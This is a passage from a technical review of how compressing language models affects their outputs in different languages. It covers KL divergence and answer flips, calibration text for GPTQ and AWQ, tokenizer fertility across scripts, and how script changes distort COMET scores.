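### Changes in token probabilities

A model's probabilities can shift before any answer flips. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures that shift. For each possible next token i, let p(i) be the probability that the original model assigns and q(i) the probability that the compressed copy assigns. Then

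KL = Σ p(i) × ln(p(i) / q(i))

The result is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as they differ more. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Suppose only two tokens are possible. The original gives them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and the copy gives them 0.45 and 0.55. The divergence is

0.60 × ln(0.60/0.45) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.55) = 0.1726 − 0.1274 = 0.0452 nats

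and the model's first choice has switched. Now suppose the probabilities move from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.80 and 0.20. They have shifted by the same 0.15, and the divergence is twice as large, at 0.094 nats, but the first choice is unchanged.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, gave 19 open models and 802 altered copies of them the same preceding text at every position and counted how often a copy ranked a different token first. For any one model and body of text, the share of changed choices grew roughly with the square root of KL, so four times the divergence meant about twice as many changed tokens. The square root arises because KL grows with the square of a small shift. In the first two-token example, halving the shift from 0.15 to 0.075 cuts the divergence to a quarter, or 0.011 nats.

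The same KL value could mean up to four times as many changed tokens for one model and text as for another. KL is an average over all tokens, and a few large shifts can dominate it. Felicio found total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, easier to interpret. Total variation is 0.15 in both examples above. In the median case, the share of changed tokens was 1.05 times the total variation, so an average of 0.04 means about 4% of token choices changed.

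### Guessing and easy questions

A score has little room to fall if the original model was close to guessing. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, Soualhi (2026) tested small Gemma and Qwen models at 4 bits on a ten-option exam in eight languages. The smaller Gemma model scored 13.3% in Yoruba before compression and 14.3% after it. Guessing would score 10%, so losing all its ability to answer in Yoruba would have lowered the model's expected score by only about three points.

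Scores can also fall below the guessing level when a model does not give valid answers. The larger Qwen model scored 3.6% in Hindi before compression and 1.5% after. In Soualhi's logs, models with such scores produced text that was not an option letter. A score that low mostly reflects a failure to follow the answer format, and a further decline in the model's Hindi could hardly lower it. The larger Gemma model scored 56.8% in Hindi on the same exam, so the problem came from the model, not the language or its script.

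Easy questions hide losses too, because the model chooses the right answer by such a wide margin that it can get noticeably worse and still choose it. On a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning, the larger Gemma model went from 92% to 93% on questions written in Hindi. The standard error of each score was about 2.7 points, so the apparent gain is within sampling error. Dutta and colleagues found that one 4-bit method flipped 8–16% of answers on MMLU but only 3–6% on an easier English test of physical reasoning.

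Many tests contain a large share of questions that are too easy or too hard to reveal a change. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with some randomness in the model's choice of words. On 5,604 questions, the model was right all ten times or wrong all ten times. Mild compression is unlikely to change whether it gets those questions right, so they make the test longer but do little to help detect damage.

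### Short answers, long answers and what scoring leaves out

Many multiple-choice tests depend on a single token, the letter of the chosen option. A long answer gives a compressed model many more chances to go wrong. If each token has an independent 1% chance of changing, a one-token answer changes 1% of the time, but a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one change (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Real changes tend to cluster, which lowers that figure, but each one also alters the text the model continues from.

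Most changes in wording do no harm, since the model may have just picked a synonym. They are more likely to do harm in mathematics problems, which take several written steps. When Dutta and colleagues tested larger models, 12–30% of answers flipped on grade-school math problems and 2–4% on trivia questions. The trivia questions were also easier, so the length of the answers may not explain the whole difference. Kübler and colleagues found that 4-bit compression flipped 20.6% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers on a version of MMLU-Pro that required it to write out a response, compared with 12.6% on a mostly multiple-choice set of six tests.

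To score a long answer, a program first has to find the final answer in the text. Singh scored the same set of mathematics answers from an uncompressed model with two different extraction rules and got accuracies of 23.2% and 56.6%. If compression changes how often a model follows the expected format, the score can therefore change when the model's ability hasn't, or better formatting can hide a decline in mathematics.

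The score depends only on the final answer, so a Japanese response can get full marks even if its explanation slips from polite verb forms into casual ones or switches to English halfway through.

A little damage may be enough to make a model switch languages. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined points in Qwen3-8B's output where a token from another language was among the likely candidates. The wrong-language token ranked first 57% of the time, but a token in the right language was among the top three 99% of the time. Because a token in the right language usually ranks near the top, a modest shift in probabilities could change the language of the output.

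Large changes of this kind have also followed other alterations to a model. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often versions of Llama 8B answered in the language of the request. For low-resource languages, the original model averaged 99.7%, and five altered versions averaged between 47.3% and 84.4%. The 70-billion-parameter versions all stayed above 99%. Response language had to be measured separately because multiple-choice accuracy doesn't capture it. An option letter is the same in every language that uses it.

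### When a flip is a loss

A flip shows that a model has changed, but not necessarily that it has become worse. Kübler and colleagues raise this objection to Dutta and colleagues' measure, and support it by counting flips after changes to Llama 3.1 8B that should not have affected its quality.

| Change to the model or how it runs | Answers that flipped | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
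| Same model, run a second time | 1.3% | +0.02 |
| Same model on different hardware | 2.7% | +0.14 |
| 8-bit weights and activations (FP8) | 8.7% | +0.04 |
| 8-bit attention, including stored results for earlier text (KV-FP8) | 9.0% | −0.79 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 |

Running the same model twice produced flips because tiny differences in the order of arithmetic can change the model's choice when two answers are nearly tied. The two 8-bit versions had almost the same flip rate, but only one had a statistically significant loss. A rule that rejected any model with more than 5% flips would have rejected both.

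Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the amount of change from its direction. If V answers flip on a test of N questions, and a fraction f of those flips are repairs, then

change in accuracy = V × (2f − 1) / N

In the opening example, V is 150 and f is 70/150, which gives −0.01, the one-point loss. Nikolić and colleagues compared 69 compressed copies of two models and found that KL predicted V well but f poorly. Across all the copies, those with higher KL scored clearly worse, mainly because the most heavily compressed ones had both high KL and low scores. Among copies close to the original in quality, they detected no relationship between KL and benchmark score. This fits with *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), which reports that six models kept their original accuracy while KL stayed below 0.01 and lost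 accuracy roughly in proportion as KL rose further.

Felicio pruned Gemma 3 4B in two ways that produced the same KL divergence on mathematics problems and nearly the same share of changed tokens. One copy lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the other gained 4.8.

Many flips happen on questions where the model was already unsure. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) found that disagreement between an 8-bit copy and a lower-precision one predicted the 8-bit copy's wrong answers no better than that copy's own uncertainty did. When a model scores close to chance, a large share of its answers can flip without meaning much. Rababah and colleagues report that Vicuna 7B and a 6-bit copy both scored 52% on a two-option test. Their figures imply that 45% of the answers flipped, but two models guessing independently would differ on about 50%. On science questions, the 6-bit copy and an 8-bit copy of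 Vicuna both scored over 10 points higher than the original, so something other than rounding, such as different evaluation software, probably added to the flips.

In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) found a similar problem in a small model that chooses between named options. Rounding its weights to 4 bits flipped 4.3% of its decisions on questions like those in its training data and 21.4% on public benchmarks. Its accuracy on the benchmarks was near chance, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean compression did five times as much harm there.

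To tell a loss from a harmless change, a developer can first compare the number of changed answers with the number that change in a simple rerun, then use McNemar's test to see whether more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. If the two counts are about even, that rules out a loss only in the ability the benchmark measures. The writing could still be worse, and to check that, readers have to compare the written answers without knowing which version produced them. Dutta and colleagues' MT-Bench result is a comparison of written answers, though it relies mainly on an LLM judge and 80 questions. They describe flips as only a warning that two models behave differently, which may or may not lead to visible harm.

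### What differs between languages

Most models score lower in some languages than in others, and a lower score has less room to fall. Suppose a model scores 80% in English and 30% in another language on a four-option test, and compression destroys half of its advantage over guessing in both. The English score falls to 52.5%, a loss of 27.5 points. The other score falls to 27.5%, a loss of 2.5 points. Measuring each score from the 25% guessing level shows the same proportional damage, but the smaller loss is much harder to distinguish from chance variation.

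Smaller test sets make this worse. When there is no true net change, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is approximately

√(churn / number of questions)

If 10% of a model's answers switch between right and wrong, the standard error of the change in score is about 0.3 points on 14,000 questions, 2 points on 250 and 3.2 points on 100. A developer with 14,000 English questions and 250 in another language could easily detect a one-point loss in English but miss a three-point loss in the other language.

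Churn may also be higher in languages that a model handles less well, because the model makes more of its decisions in them by a narrow margin. Some evidence for this comes from *steering*, a technique that alters a model's internal activations as it runs. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that steering usually flipped no more than a few percent of answers, but consistently flipped more in low-resource languages. In that study, the flips accompanied larger gains in accuracy, so higher churn was not a sign of harm.

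Measurements of KL by language are rare. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) tested a correction for rounding errors in a model's final layer on 256 parallel sentences in six languages. The correction, chosen using English text, reduced English KL for two multilingual models, XGLM and BLOOM, with all three rounding methods tested. It also reduced XGLM's KL in the other five languages. But it raised BLOOM's KL by 67.3% in Arabic and 13.4% in Hindi with the simplest rounding method, and by 82.7% in Hindi with another. A developer who checked only English would have thought the correction improved BLOOM. Because XGLM improved in the same languages, their scripts alone cannot explain the failure.

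A model can get better at predicting text without answering questions more accurately. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* describes a correction for 3-bit models that adapts to the language of the text. The correction improved perplexity, but it did not improve multiple-choice accuracy in nine languages, even with about 14,000 questions in each.

Nobody appears to have published flip counts by language for a compressed model. Felicio's measurements cover only English and machine-translated Portuguese, both in the Latin script. It is therefore unknown whether a stable score hides more flips in Arabic or Japanese than in English.

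## Does compression harm non-Latin-script languages more than others?

Marchisio and colleagues found that compression to 4 bits or more caused slightly larger benchmark losses in non-Latin-script languages than in Latin-script ones. The differences are much larger in small models compressed to 3 bits, where scores fall far more in Arabic, Korean and Japanese than in English, French or Spanish. But losses can be as large or larger in Latin-script languages with little training text, such as Zulu and Hausa, so script alone does not explain the pattern.

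### Perplexity at 3 bits

The largest differences come from Thomas's *Language-Conditional Dequantization*. Thomas compressed Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B to 3 bits with GPTQ, calibrating on 128 samples of English web text, then measured perplexity on 32 other web texts in each of nine languages. The table gives the compressed model's perplexity divided by the original's, so 1.35 means a 35% rise.

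| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| Spanish | 1.60 | 1.66 |
| French | 1.64 | 1.71 |
| Russian | 2.12 | 2.39 |
| Chinese | 2.39 | 2.89 |
| Hindi | 2.73 | 2.14 |
| Japanese | 3.04 | 2.79 |
| Korean | 3.49 | 3.00 |
| Arabic | 4.37 | 3.65 |

In Arabic, Qwen's perplexity rose from 8.0 to 34.9, which means the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave the correct next tokens fell from 12.5% to 2.9%. In English, that mean fell only from 7.3% to 5.4%.

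Tokenizers often cut Arabic words into more pieces, and the last pieces of a word are easy to predict from the first, so Qwen's starting perplexity can be lower in Arabic than in English even if it doesn't know Arabic better. Dividing by the original perplexity removes this difference, but the ratio still understates the loss per sentence in languages that need more tokens. The English test texts, however, came from the same web corpus as the calibration texts, which favours English. That advantage can't explain the whole pattern, because French and Spanish, like Arabic, had no calibration text, and their perplexity rose much less.

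This loss is easy to see in perplexity, but much of it doesn't show in accuracy. On Global MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU with about 14,000 questions per language, the compressed Qwen model lost 22.9 points in English, 21.9 in Korean and 21.4 in Japanese. The original model had scored lower in Korean and Japanese than in English, so these similar drops removed a larger share of its advantage over guessing, which would score 25%. The compressed model kept 42% of that advantage in English, 21% in Japanese and 12% in Korean.

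### Translation at 4 and 2 bits

The languages rank differently in translation. In *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025), Marie and Fujita compressed five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 70 billion weights and tested them on translation between English and 55 languages and dialects. At 4 bits they used AWQ, AutoRound, GGUF (a format popular for running models on personal computers) and bitsandbytes, which needs no calibration data. Only GGUF and AutoRound could also compress to 2 bits. Marie and Fujita scored the translations with COMET and published tables for six languages.

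At 4 bits, three of the methods lowered the COMET score of the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, by at most 0.7 points when it translated from English into any of the six languages. Bitsandbytes lowered it by up to 2.5 points. Smaller models lost more, and their losses varied more. When translating into English, Llama 3.1 8B lost at most 0.6 points with French and 1.6 with Japanese, but 4.0 to 11.2 with Bengali, depending on the method. Meta lists neither Japanese nor Bengali among the model's supported languages, so official support does not explain the difference between those two.

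The next table shows how far COMET fell at 2 bits when the models translated from English.

| | French | Polish | Zulu | Japanese | Bengali | Malayalam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, GGUF | −1.6 | −6.1 | −4.3 | −2.0 | −16.2 | −17.3 |
| Qwen3 32B, GGUF | −1.2 | −3.7 | −10.9 | −1.1 | −5.3 | −9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, GGUF | −1.2 | −1.9 | −8.8 | −1.4 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, AutoRound | −2.3 | −7.4 | −25.7 | −3.9 | −12.5 | −13.6 |

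Japanese lost at most slightly more than French, and always less than Polish, which uses the Latin script. Zulu, which also uses the Latin script, lost the most in the two larger models. Resource level fits these results much better than script does.

The comparison between languages is only approximate, because a COMET point does not mean the same thing in Zulu as in Japanese. Marie and Fujita warn of this and add that COMET can give high scores to empty output or text in the wrong language. Low starting scores also distort the comparison. Qwen3 8B scored only 42.0 in Zulu before compression, so its score had less room to fall, and the smallest model's Zulu score rose from 27.3 to 31.2 at 2 bits.

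Each score comes from a single run, without human ratings, and some results are odd. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B's translations from Bengali scored 32.6 on chrF before compression, 18.7 at 4 bits and 34.3 at 2 bits. Rounding damage should not disappear at lower precision, so the 4-bit model may have had a specific fault, such as answering in the wrong language. COMET scores dipped less, from 72.4 before compression to 67.5 at 4 bits and 70.0 at 2 bits.

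### How calibration text guides the rounding

The leading explanation for uneven losses is that developers usually calibrate on English text. *Calibrating Beyond English* (Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett, 2026) explains how GPTQ and AWQ use that text.

GPTQ rounds a layer's weights one column at a time, and after each step it adjusts the weights still to come to make up for the error. To work out the adjustments, it runs the calibration text through the model, records the layer's inputs X and computes

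H = 2XXᵀ + λI

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. H captures which inputs tend to be large, and which tend to be large together. After rounding weight w(j) to q(j), GPTQ changes each remaining weight w(k) to

w(k) − (w(j) − q(j)) × H⁻¹(j,k) / H⁻¹(j,j)

Suppose a layer has two inputs with weights 0.14 and 0.13, and the weights must be rounded to multiples of 0.1. If both inputs equal 1 in English text, the correct output is 0.27. Plain rounding gives 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.20, an error of 0.07. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.1, adds the missing 0.04 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.17 to 0.2. The output is then 0.30, an error of 0.03.

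Now suppose Korean text activates only the second input, so the correct output is 0.13. Plain rounding gives 0.10, an error of 0.03. GPTQ gives 0.20, an error of 0.07, so the adjustment that helped English harms Korean.

AWQ uses the calibration text to find the input channels with the highest average activations. It multiplies their weights by a factor before rounding and divides by the same factor afterwards, which usually reduces the rounding error. For example, when rounding to the nearest 0.1, a weight of 0.14 becomes 0.1. If AWQ doubles the weight first, it gets 0.28, which rounds to 0.3 and halves to 0.15. If the calibration text is in English, a channel that is active mainly in Korean has a low average, so AWQ protects its weights less.

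Chimoto and colleagues found that the same channels dominated in AWQ whichever language they used for calibration, and only the size of the activations changed. But GPTQ's matrix H differed considerably between calibration languages.

### What happens when the calibration text changes

Chimoto and colleagues compressed Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to 4 bits with both methods and eight calibration sets, then measured perplexity on Wikipedia text in ten languages. Five of the calibration sets were each in one language (English, French, Swahili, Chinese or isiXhosa), and three were multilingual. The table shows the ratio of compressed to original perplexity for plain 4-bit rounding, which needs no calibration text, and for GPTQ with two of the calibration sets.

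| | Llama, plain rounding | Llama, GPTQ, English text | Llama, GPTQ, ten languages | Qwen, GPTQ, English text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| French | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| Chinese | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| Yoruba | 1.24 | 1.28 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| isiXhosa | 1.22 | 1.29 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| Zulu | 1.27 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.11 |
| Swahili | 1.20 | 1.34 | 1.11 | 1.14 |
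| Sesotho | 1.32 | 1.62 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| Igbo | 1.33 | 1.66 | 1.27 | 1.10 |
| Hausa | 1.42 | 1.73 | 1.30 | 1.11 |

In Llama, GPTQ with English calibration did worse than plain rounding in all nine other languages and barely better in English. Calibrating on equal amounts of all ten languages sharply reduced the losses without hurting English. English calibration therefore causes only part of the uneven damage, since plain rounding alone raised perplexity by 42% in Hausa and 14% in English. The damage varied less across languages in Qwen, which fits von Rad and colleagues' finding that compressing the same two models with GPTQ lowered Llama's multilingual exam score much more than Qwen's.

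The benefit depends on more than matching the language. When Chimoto and colleagues calibrated Llama with GPTQ on source code alone, perplexity was lower than with English text in all ten languages. Calibrating on Swahili made perplexity worse in all ten, including Swahili. They attribute this to the narrow range of activations in the Swahili set, so variety in the calibration text may matter as much as its language.

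AWQ was much less sensitive to the calibration language, and no single-language or multilingual set changed its average perplexity by more than 3% compared with English calibration. These results are hard to compare with the original model, because the AWQ copies had lower perplexity than the uncompressed Llama in several languages (10.2 against 13.4 in Zulu). Compression is unlikely to have improved the model that much, so the two may have been evaluated differently.

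Lower perplexity brought little gain in accuracy. Calibrating GPTQ on ten languages instead of English raised Llama's average from 65.0% to 65.8% on a story-completion test and from 48.9% to 50.2% on Global MMLU, both gains of about one standard error. Calibrating on Chinese lowered Chinese perplexity by 8%, but accuracy on a Chinese test of logical inference fell from 39.2% to 35.3%. Guessing would have scored about 33% on that test, so it is poor evidence of whether the calibration helped or hurt accuracy.

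Other experiments have also found limited benefits from changing the calibration language:

- Marie and Fujita recalibrated Llama 3.1 8B on Bengali. At 2 bits, its COMET score from English to Bengali rose from 44.9 to 48.0, still far below the original's 75.6. At 4 bits it did not change.
- Borgersen and Goodwin's finding that calibration language made no significant difference held even at 2 bits, after allowing for the number of tests they ran.
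- Han (2026), in *Beyond Bitwidth*, compressed Qwen3 8B to a mixture of 3 and 4 bits and replaced half the calibration text with Korean. Korean accuracy rose by 2.2 points, within the margin of error, but accuracy on reasoning questions fell by 12.3.

The age of the model and the compression method matter as well. *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs* (Paglieri, Dash and colleagues, 2024) found that calibrating an older model, OPT 6.7B, on most non-Latin-script languages severely reduced its accuracy on English tasks. Newer models hardly changed, but the researchers did not test them on tasks in other languages. *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (2026) reports that GPTQ and AWQ gained little at 3 bits from calibration text chosen to suit the tasks on which a model's performance had dropped most. Two methods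 that repeatedly revise their rounding gained more, at 2 bits.

### Separating script from resource level

The seven African languages that Chimoto and colleagues tested all use the Latin script, which helps separate the effect of script from that of resource level. With English-calibrated GPTQ, Llama's perplexity rose by 62% to 73% in Sesotho, Igbo and Hausa, but by only 29% in Chinese, so compression can do serious harm in Latin-script languages too. In Qwen, however, Chinese had the largest rise of the ten languages, at 17%, even though Qwen's developers designed it for Chinese as well as English. A large amount of training text therefore does not guarantee that compression will do less harm in a language.

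Soualhi avoided the problem of calibration language by using a 4-bit method that needs no calibration text. On exam questions, the larger Gemma 4 model lost 11.4 points in Arabic, 3.9 in Hindi and 4.3 in English, while the larger Qwen 3.5 model lost 2.7 points in Arabic and gained 0.2 in English. Both lost about 7 points in Swahili. Soualhi suggests that the models' tokenizers and training data explain the different Arabic results, but did not test this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) found that damage differed twofold between English and Chinese with a 3-bit method that also uses no calibration data.

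The best evidence for a separate effect of script comes from the perplexity study, because all nine of its languages have plenty of text. But distance from English could account for much of the ranking. Russian and Hindi, which are distantly related to English, lost more than French and Spanish but less than Arabic, Japanese and Korean, which are unrelated to it. Marie and Fujita have released their scores for all 55 languages, so it should be possible to compare related languages in different scripts, at least for translation.

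### Repairing a compressed model

Recalibrating means compressing the model again and distributing a new copy. Thomas instead leaves the compressed weights alone and adds a small correction to each layer, chosen by the language of the input:

corrected output = Wx + ½ABx

Here x is the layer's input, W is the matrix of compressed weights, and A and B are narrow matrices that together add 0.12% to the model's size for each language. Thomas trained A and B on 256 texts per language.

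The correction removed 70% to 83% of the rise in perplexity in most of the non-Latin-script languages. The exceptions were Russian with Qwen (57%) and Hindi with Llama (69%). In French and Spanish, the rise was much smaller, and the correction removed 36% to 54% of it. After correction, Qwen's perplexity ratios ranged from 1.30 in Hindi to 1.71 in Arabic, so most of the difference between languages disappeared.

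Some of that improvement may have come from ordinary training on web text in each language, because the uncompressed model did not receive the same training. Having a separate correction for each language also mattered less than the method's name suggests. In Qwen, a single correction trained on four languages together recovered 64.6% on average, and separate ones recovered 65.4%, though the separate correction did 9 points better in Arabic.

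Accuracy recovered much less than perplexity. The corrections restored 28% of the accuracy Qwen lost outside English, 17% of what Llama lost, and only 8.5% of what a larger Qwen model with 7 billion weights lost. Thomas attributes Llama's weaker recovery to errors in its early and middle layers, which pass through many later layers. Correcting only the lower half of Llama recovered 10 percentage points more of the perplexity loss than correcting every layer, but it recovered only 9.5% of the lost accuracy, compared with 17%.

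### 8 bits, larger models and newer formats

Compressing a model to 8 bits often causes losses too small to measure, even in non-Latin-script languages. *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* reports that an 8-bit copy of Qwen 2.5 7B stayed within 0.6 points of the original on five Bangla tests. Llama 3.1 8B stayed within 0.7 points on four of them but lost 2.5 on the fifth, a Bangla version of MMLU. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B fell by as much as 31.6 points, but its compressed copy appears to have had further training, so compression may not be the cause.

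Large models can also score about as well after 4-bit compression as before it. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on an Nvidia model, gives average scores on a multilingual exam of 79.35% for the original model, 79.21% for the 8-bit version, and 79.37% for the version in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. These averages could still hide a loss in one of the languages.

Han reports results for Korean and English, using different tests for each language. In NVFP4, Qwen3 8B lost 1.5 points in Korean and 0.9 in English. With 3-bit GPTQ, it lost 7.4 in Korean and 5.7 in English. The NVFP4 loss in Korean was small even though many answers flipped, with 18% of the original model's right answers becoming wrong. Given the accuracy scores, about 9% of all Korean questions went from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right. Han does not give the matching figure for English.

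A newer Nvidia model did lose accuracy at 4 bits. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVFP4 lowered the Super model's average on the same multilingual exam from 76.91% to 73.76%. Its COMET score for translation from English fell only from 84.80 to 84.76, so a developer who checked only translation would have seen almost no loss.

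## What do tokenization and script do to models and text-similarity metrics?

A tokenizer that cuts a sentence into more pieces gives a language model more tokens to predict correctly. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. In its byte-level form, the vocabulary starts with the 256 possible bytes. A program finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large sample of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full, often at 100,000 to 260,000 tokens. If most of the sample is English, common English words soon become single tokens. Words in a script that rarely appears in the sample stay split into short pieces, some of them single bytes that are only part of a character.

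OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) gives token counts for one greeting in 20 languages. The greeting begins "Hello, my name is GPT-4o" in English and "నమస్కారము, నా పేరు జీపీటీ-4o" in Telugu. "Hello" takes 5 bytes in UTF-8, and the Telugu word takes 27. The table shows how many tokens the whole greeting needed with OpenAI's previous tokenizer and with GPT-4o's new one.

| | Script | Previous tokenizer | GPT-4o tokenizer |
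|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 27 | 24 |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 39 | 23 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 34 | 24 |
| Japanese | Japanese | 37 | 26 |
| Arabic | Arabic | 53 | 26 |
| Turkish | Latin | 39 | 30 |
| Vietnamese | Latin | 46 | 30 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 90 | 31 |
| Telugu | Telugu | 159 | 45 |

For one greeting, Telugu needed 5.9 times as many tokens as English with the older tokenizer and 1.9 times as many with the newer one. With the newer tokenizer, Turkish and Vietnamese needed more tokens than Russian, Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, although both use Latin letters. One greeting is a tiny sample, but larger measurements also show that script explains only part of the difference in token counts.

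### How many tokens different languages need

*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) looked for the cause by training new tokenizers on translations of the same content, with one language for each script. Token counts still differed, so a language's share of the training text cannot be the only reason.

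Newer tokenizers have narrowed many of these gaps. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) found that a token covers 5.5 times as much Hindi text in Gemma 3 as in GPT-2, while English gained less than 10%. But some scripts have hardly benefited. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) compared tokens per word in 19 African languages with English. Amharic, which has its own script, needed 7.36 times as many as English with GPT-5's tokenizer and 2.47 times as many with Gemma 4's. Text in N'Ko, a West African script, needed 8.92 and 8.73 times as many, respectively. People write Bambara in both N'Ko and Latin letters, and its Latin form needed only 1.98 times as many tokens as English with GPT-5's tokenizer.

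These ratios probably overstate the extra tokens that Amharic needs for the same content, because one Amharic word often means what English takes several words to say. Somide also cites *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026), which measured about 3.1 tokens per word in both Greek and Maltese, which uses the Latin script, against 1.2 in English. Gubler warns against comparing token fertility across languages when the unit changes, since researchers usually count tokens per word in Hindi but per character in Thai or Chinese.

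A low token count can also be misleading. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that T5, an older model trained on four European languages, tokenizes Chinese five times as efficiently as English. This is probably because T5's tokenizer replaces characters missing from its vocabulary with a single placeholder, which lowers the token count but discards the text.

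### Do more tokens mean more damage?

Small risks of error at each token add up over a long answer, so compressing a model could degrade its answers more in a language that needs more tokens. If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of an error, a 200-token answer has an 18% chance of containing at least one. If the same answer takes 600 tokens in another language, the chance is 45%.

Real errors aren't independent, and models often recover, for instance by finishing a sentence correctly after an odd word. The risk per token may also be lower in the language that needs more tokens, since the later pieces of a split word are easier to predict. If the risk for a whole-word token is split evenly across three pieces, each piece has a risk of about 0.033%, and the chance of an error in the 600-token answer is again 18%.

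Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether token fertility predicts how much a language loses under compression. Soualhi suggests that fertility explains why the smaller Qwen 3.5 model fell from 23.6% to 7.5% on Russian exam questions at 4 bits, but did not measure fertility. The larger Qwen 3.5 model rose from 61.2% to 62.8% on the same questions. Models in one generation of a family normally share a tokenizer, so fertility alone is unlikely to explain the smaller model's fall. The exam also asked for a one-token answer, so errors could not build up over a long response.

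Most of the related evidence concerns how well uncompressed models perform in a language. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared accuracy with fertility for ten models and five exam subjects, mostly in African languages. Accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 comparisons, 24 of which were statistically significant. But languages with little training text also tend to have high fertility, as the paper acknowledges, so the pattern does not show that extra tokens cause the errors.

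Experiments that change the tokenizer itself give more mixed results. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares 123 models, trained with 54 tokenizers, using bits per byte. This metric is similar to perplexity but counts bytes instead of tokens, so results from different tokenizers are comparable, and lower is better. The choice of tokenizer affected results in every language, most of all in those with the least training text. Yet giving those languages a larger share of the text used to build the tokenizer made their results worse.

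*TokEval* (2026) offers a possible reason. A vocabulary that covers more languages has longer, rarer tokens, which a model may not see often enough to learn well. In a test of 215 languages, most of them absent from the training data, higher fertility was associated with lower (better) bits per byte, with a correlation of −0.57. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) also found that fewer tokens did not guarantee better results. Gemma 2 2B used the fewest tokens per Nepali word (2.72) but had worse bits per byte than Llama 3.2 3B, which used 2.94 tokens per word. Gemma was also the smaller model, so the tokenizer may not be responsible.

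The closest evidence on fragility is an experiment by Ghosh and Jyothi, cited by Salvin and Hingmire (2026) in *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts*, that cut the same text into tokens in unusual ways. Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.7% of its performance on average, with the largest losses in the languages that its tokenizer normally splits most. However, this experiment disturbed the model's input, whereas compression rounds its weights. A language's low initial performance could instead explain why compression losses are uneven. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* reports that languages with lower scores before compression generally lost more, and these are often the high-fertility languages. Compressing the 123 models trained with different tokenizers would help separate the two explanations, because the same language would have different fertility in different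 models.

### Tokens that a compressed model can no longer choose

Compression can also damage the vocabulary directly. The last layer of a model holds a row of weights for each token, used to score that token as a candidate for the next one. If two tokens have the rows (0.31, 0.48) and (0.29, 0.52), rounding to one decimal place turns both into (0.3, 0.5). The two tokens then always get the same score, so neither can score highest alone. Pappalardo (2026), in *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs*, calls a token silenced when no internal state of the model can give it a higher score than every other token.

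In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, rounding the last layer to 8 bits silenced 550 of 2,550 Thai tokens but only 12 of 94,739 Latin-script tokens. Pappalardo attributes this to rare tokens, whose rows hardly moved apart during training and so merge easily when rounded. Thai has many such tokens in this vocabulary. Russian, Japanese and Korean lost no tokens at 8 bits, so a non-Latin script alone was not enough to cause the problem.

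Accuracy on a Thai multiple-choice reading test did not fall (32.1% before, 35.3% after), but the test doesn't show whether the model can still write Thai well. The silenced tokens don't settle this either, because a model can often spell the same word with shorter tokens, and random sampling may still choose a tied token. Pappalardo did not ask Thai readers to compare answers. The effect depends on the model and method. Rounding to 8 bits silenced no further tokens in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and AWQ avoids the problem by leaving the last layer at 16 bits.

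### How a change of script affects COMET

COMET has its own tokenizer, so script can distort the measurement as well as the model's output. Salvin and Hingmire tested this on machine translations from English into five Indian languages, with 1,400 per language. Human annotators had already marked the errors using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme that grades each error by type and severity. The researchers automatically transliterated the translations and their references into Latin letters, kept the human ratings, and ran COMET again.

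The table gives COMET's average score and its rank correlation with the human ratings. A correlation of 1 means COMET and the annotators ranked the translations in the same order.

| | COMET, native script | COMET, Latin script | Correlation, native script | Correlation, Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 85.7 | 70.6 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Tamil | 84.9 | 77.7 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
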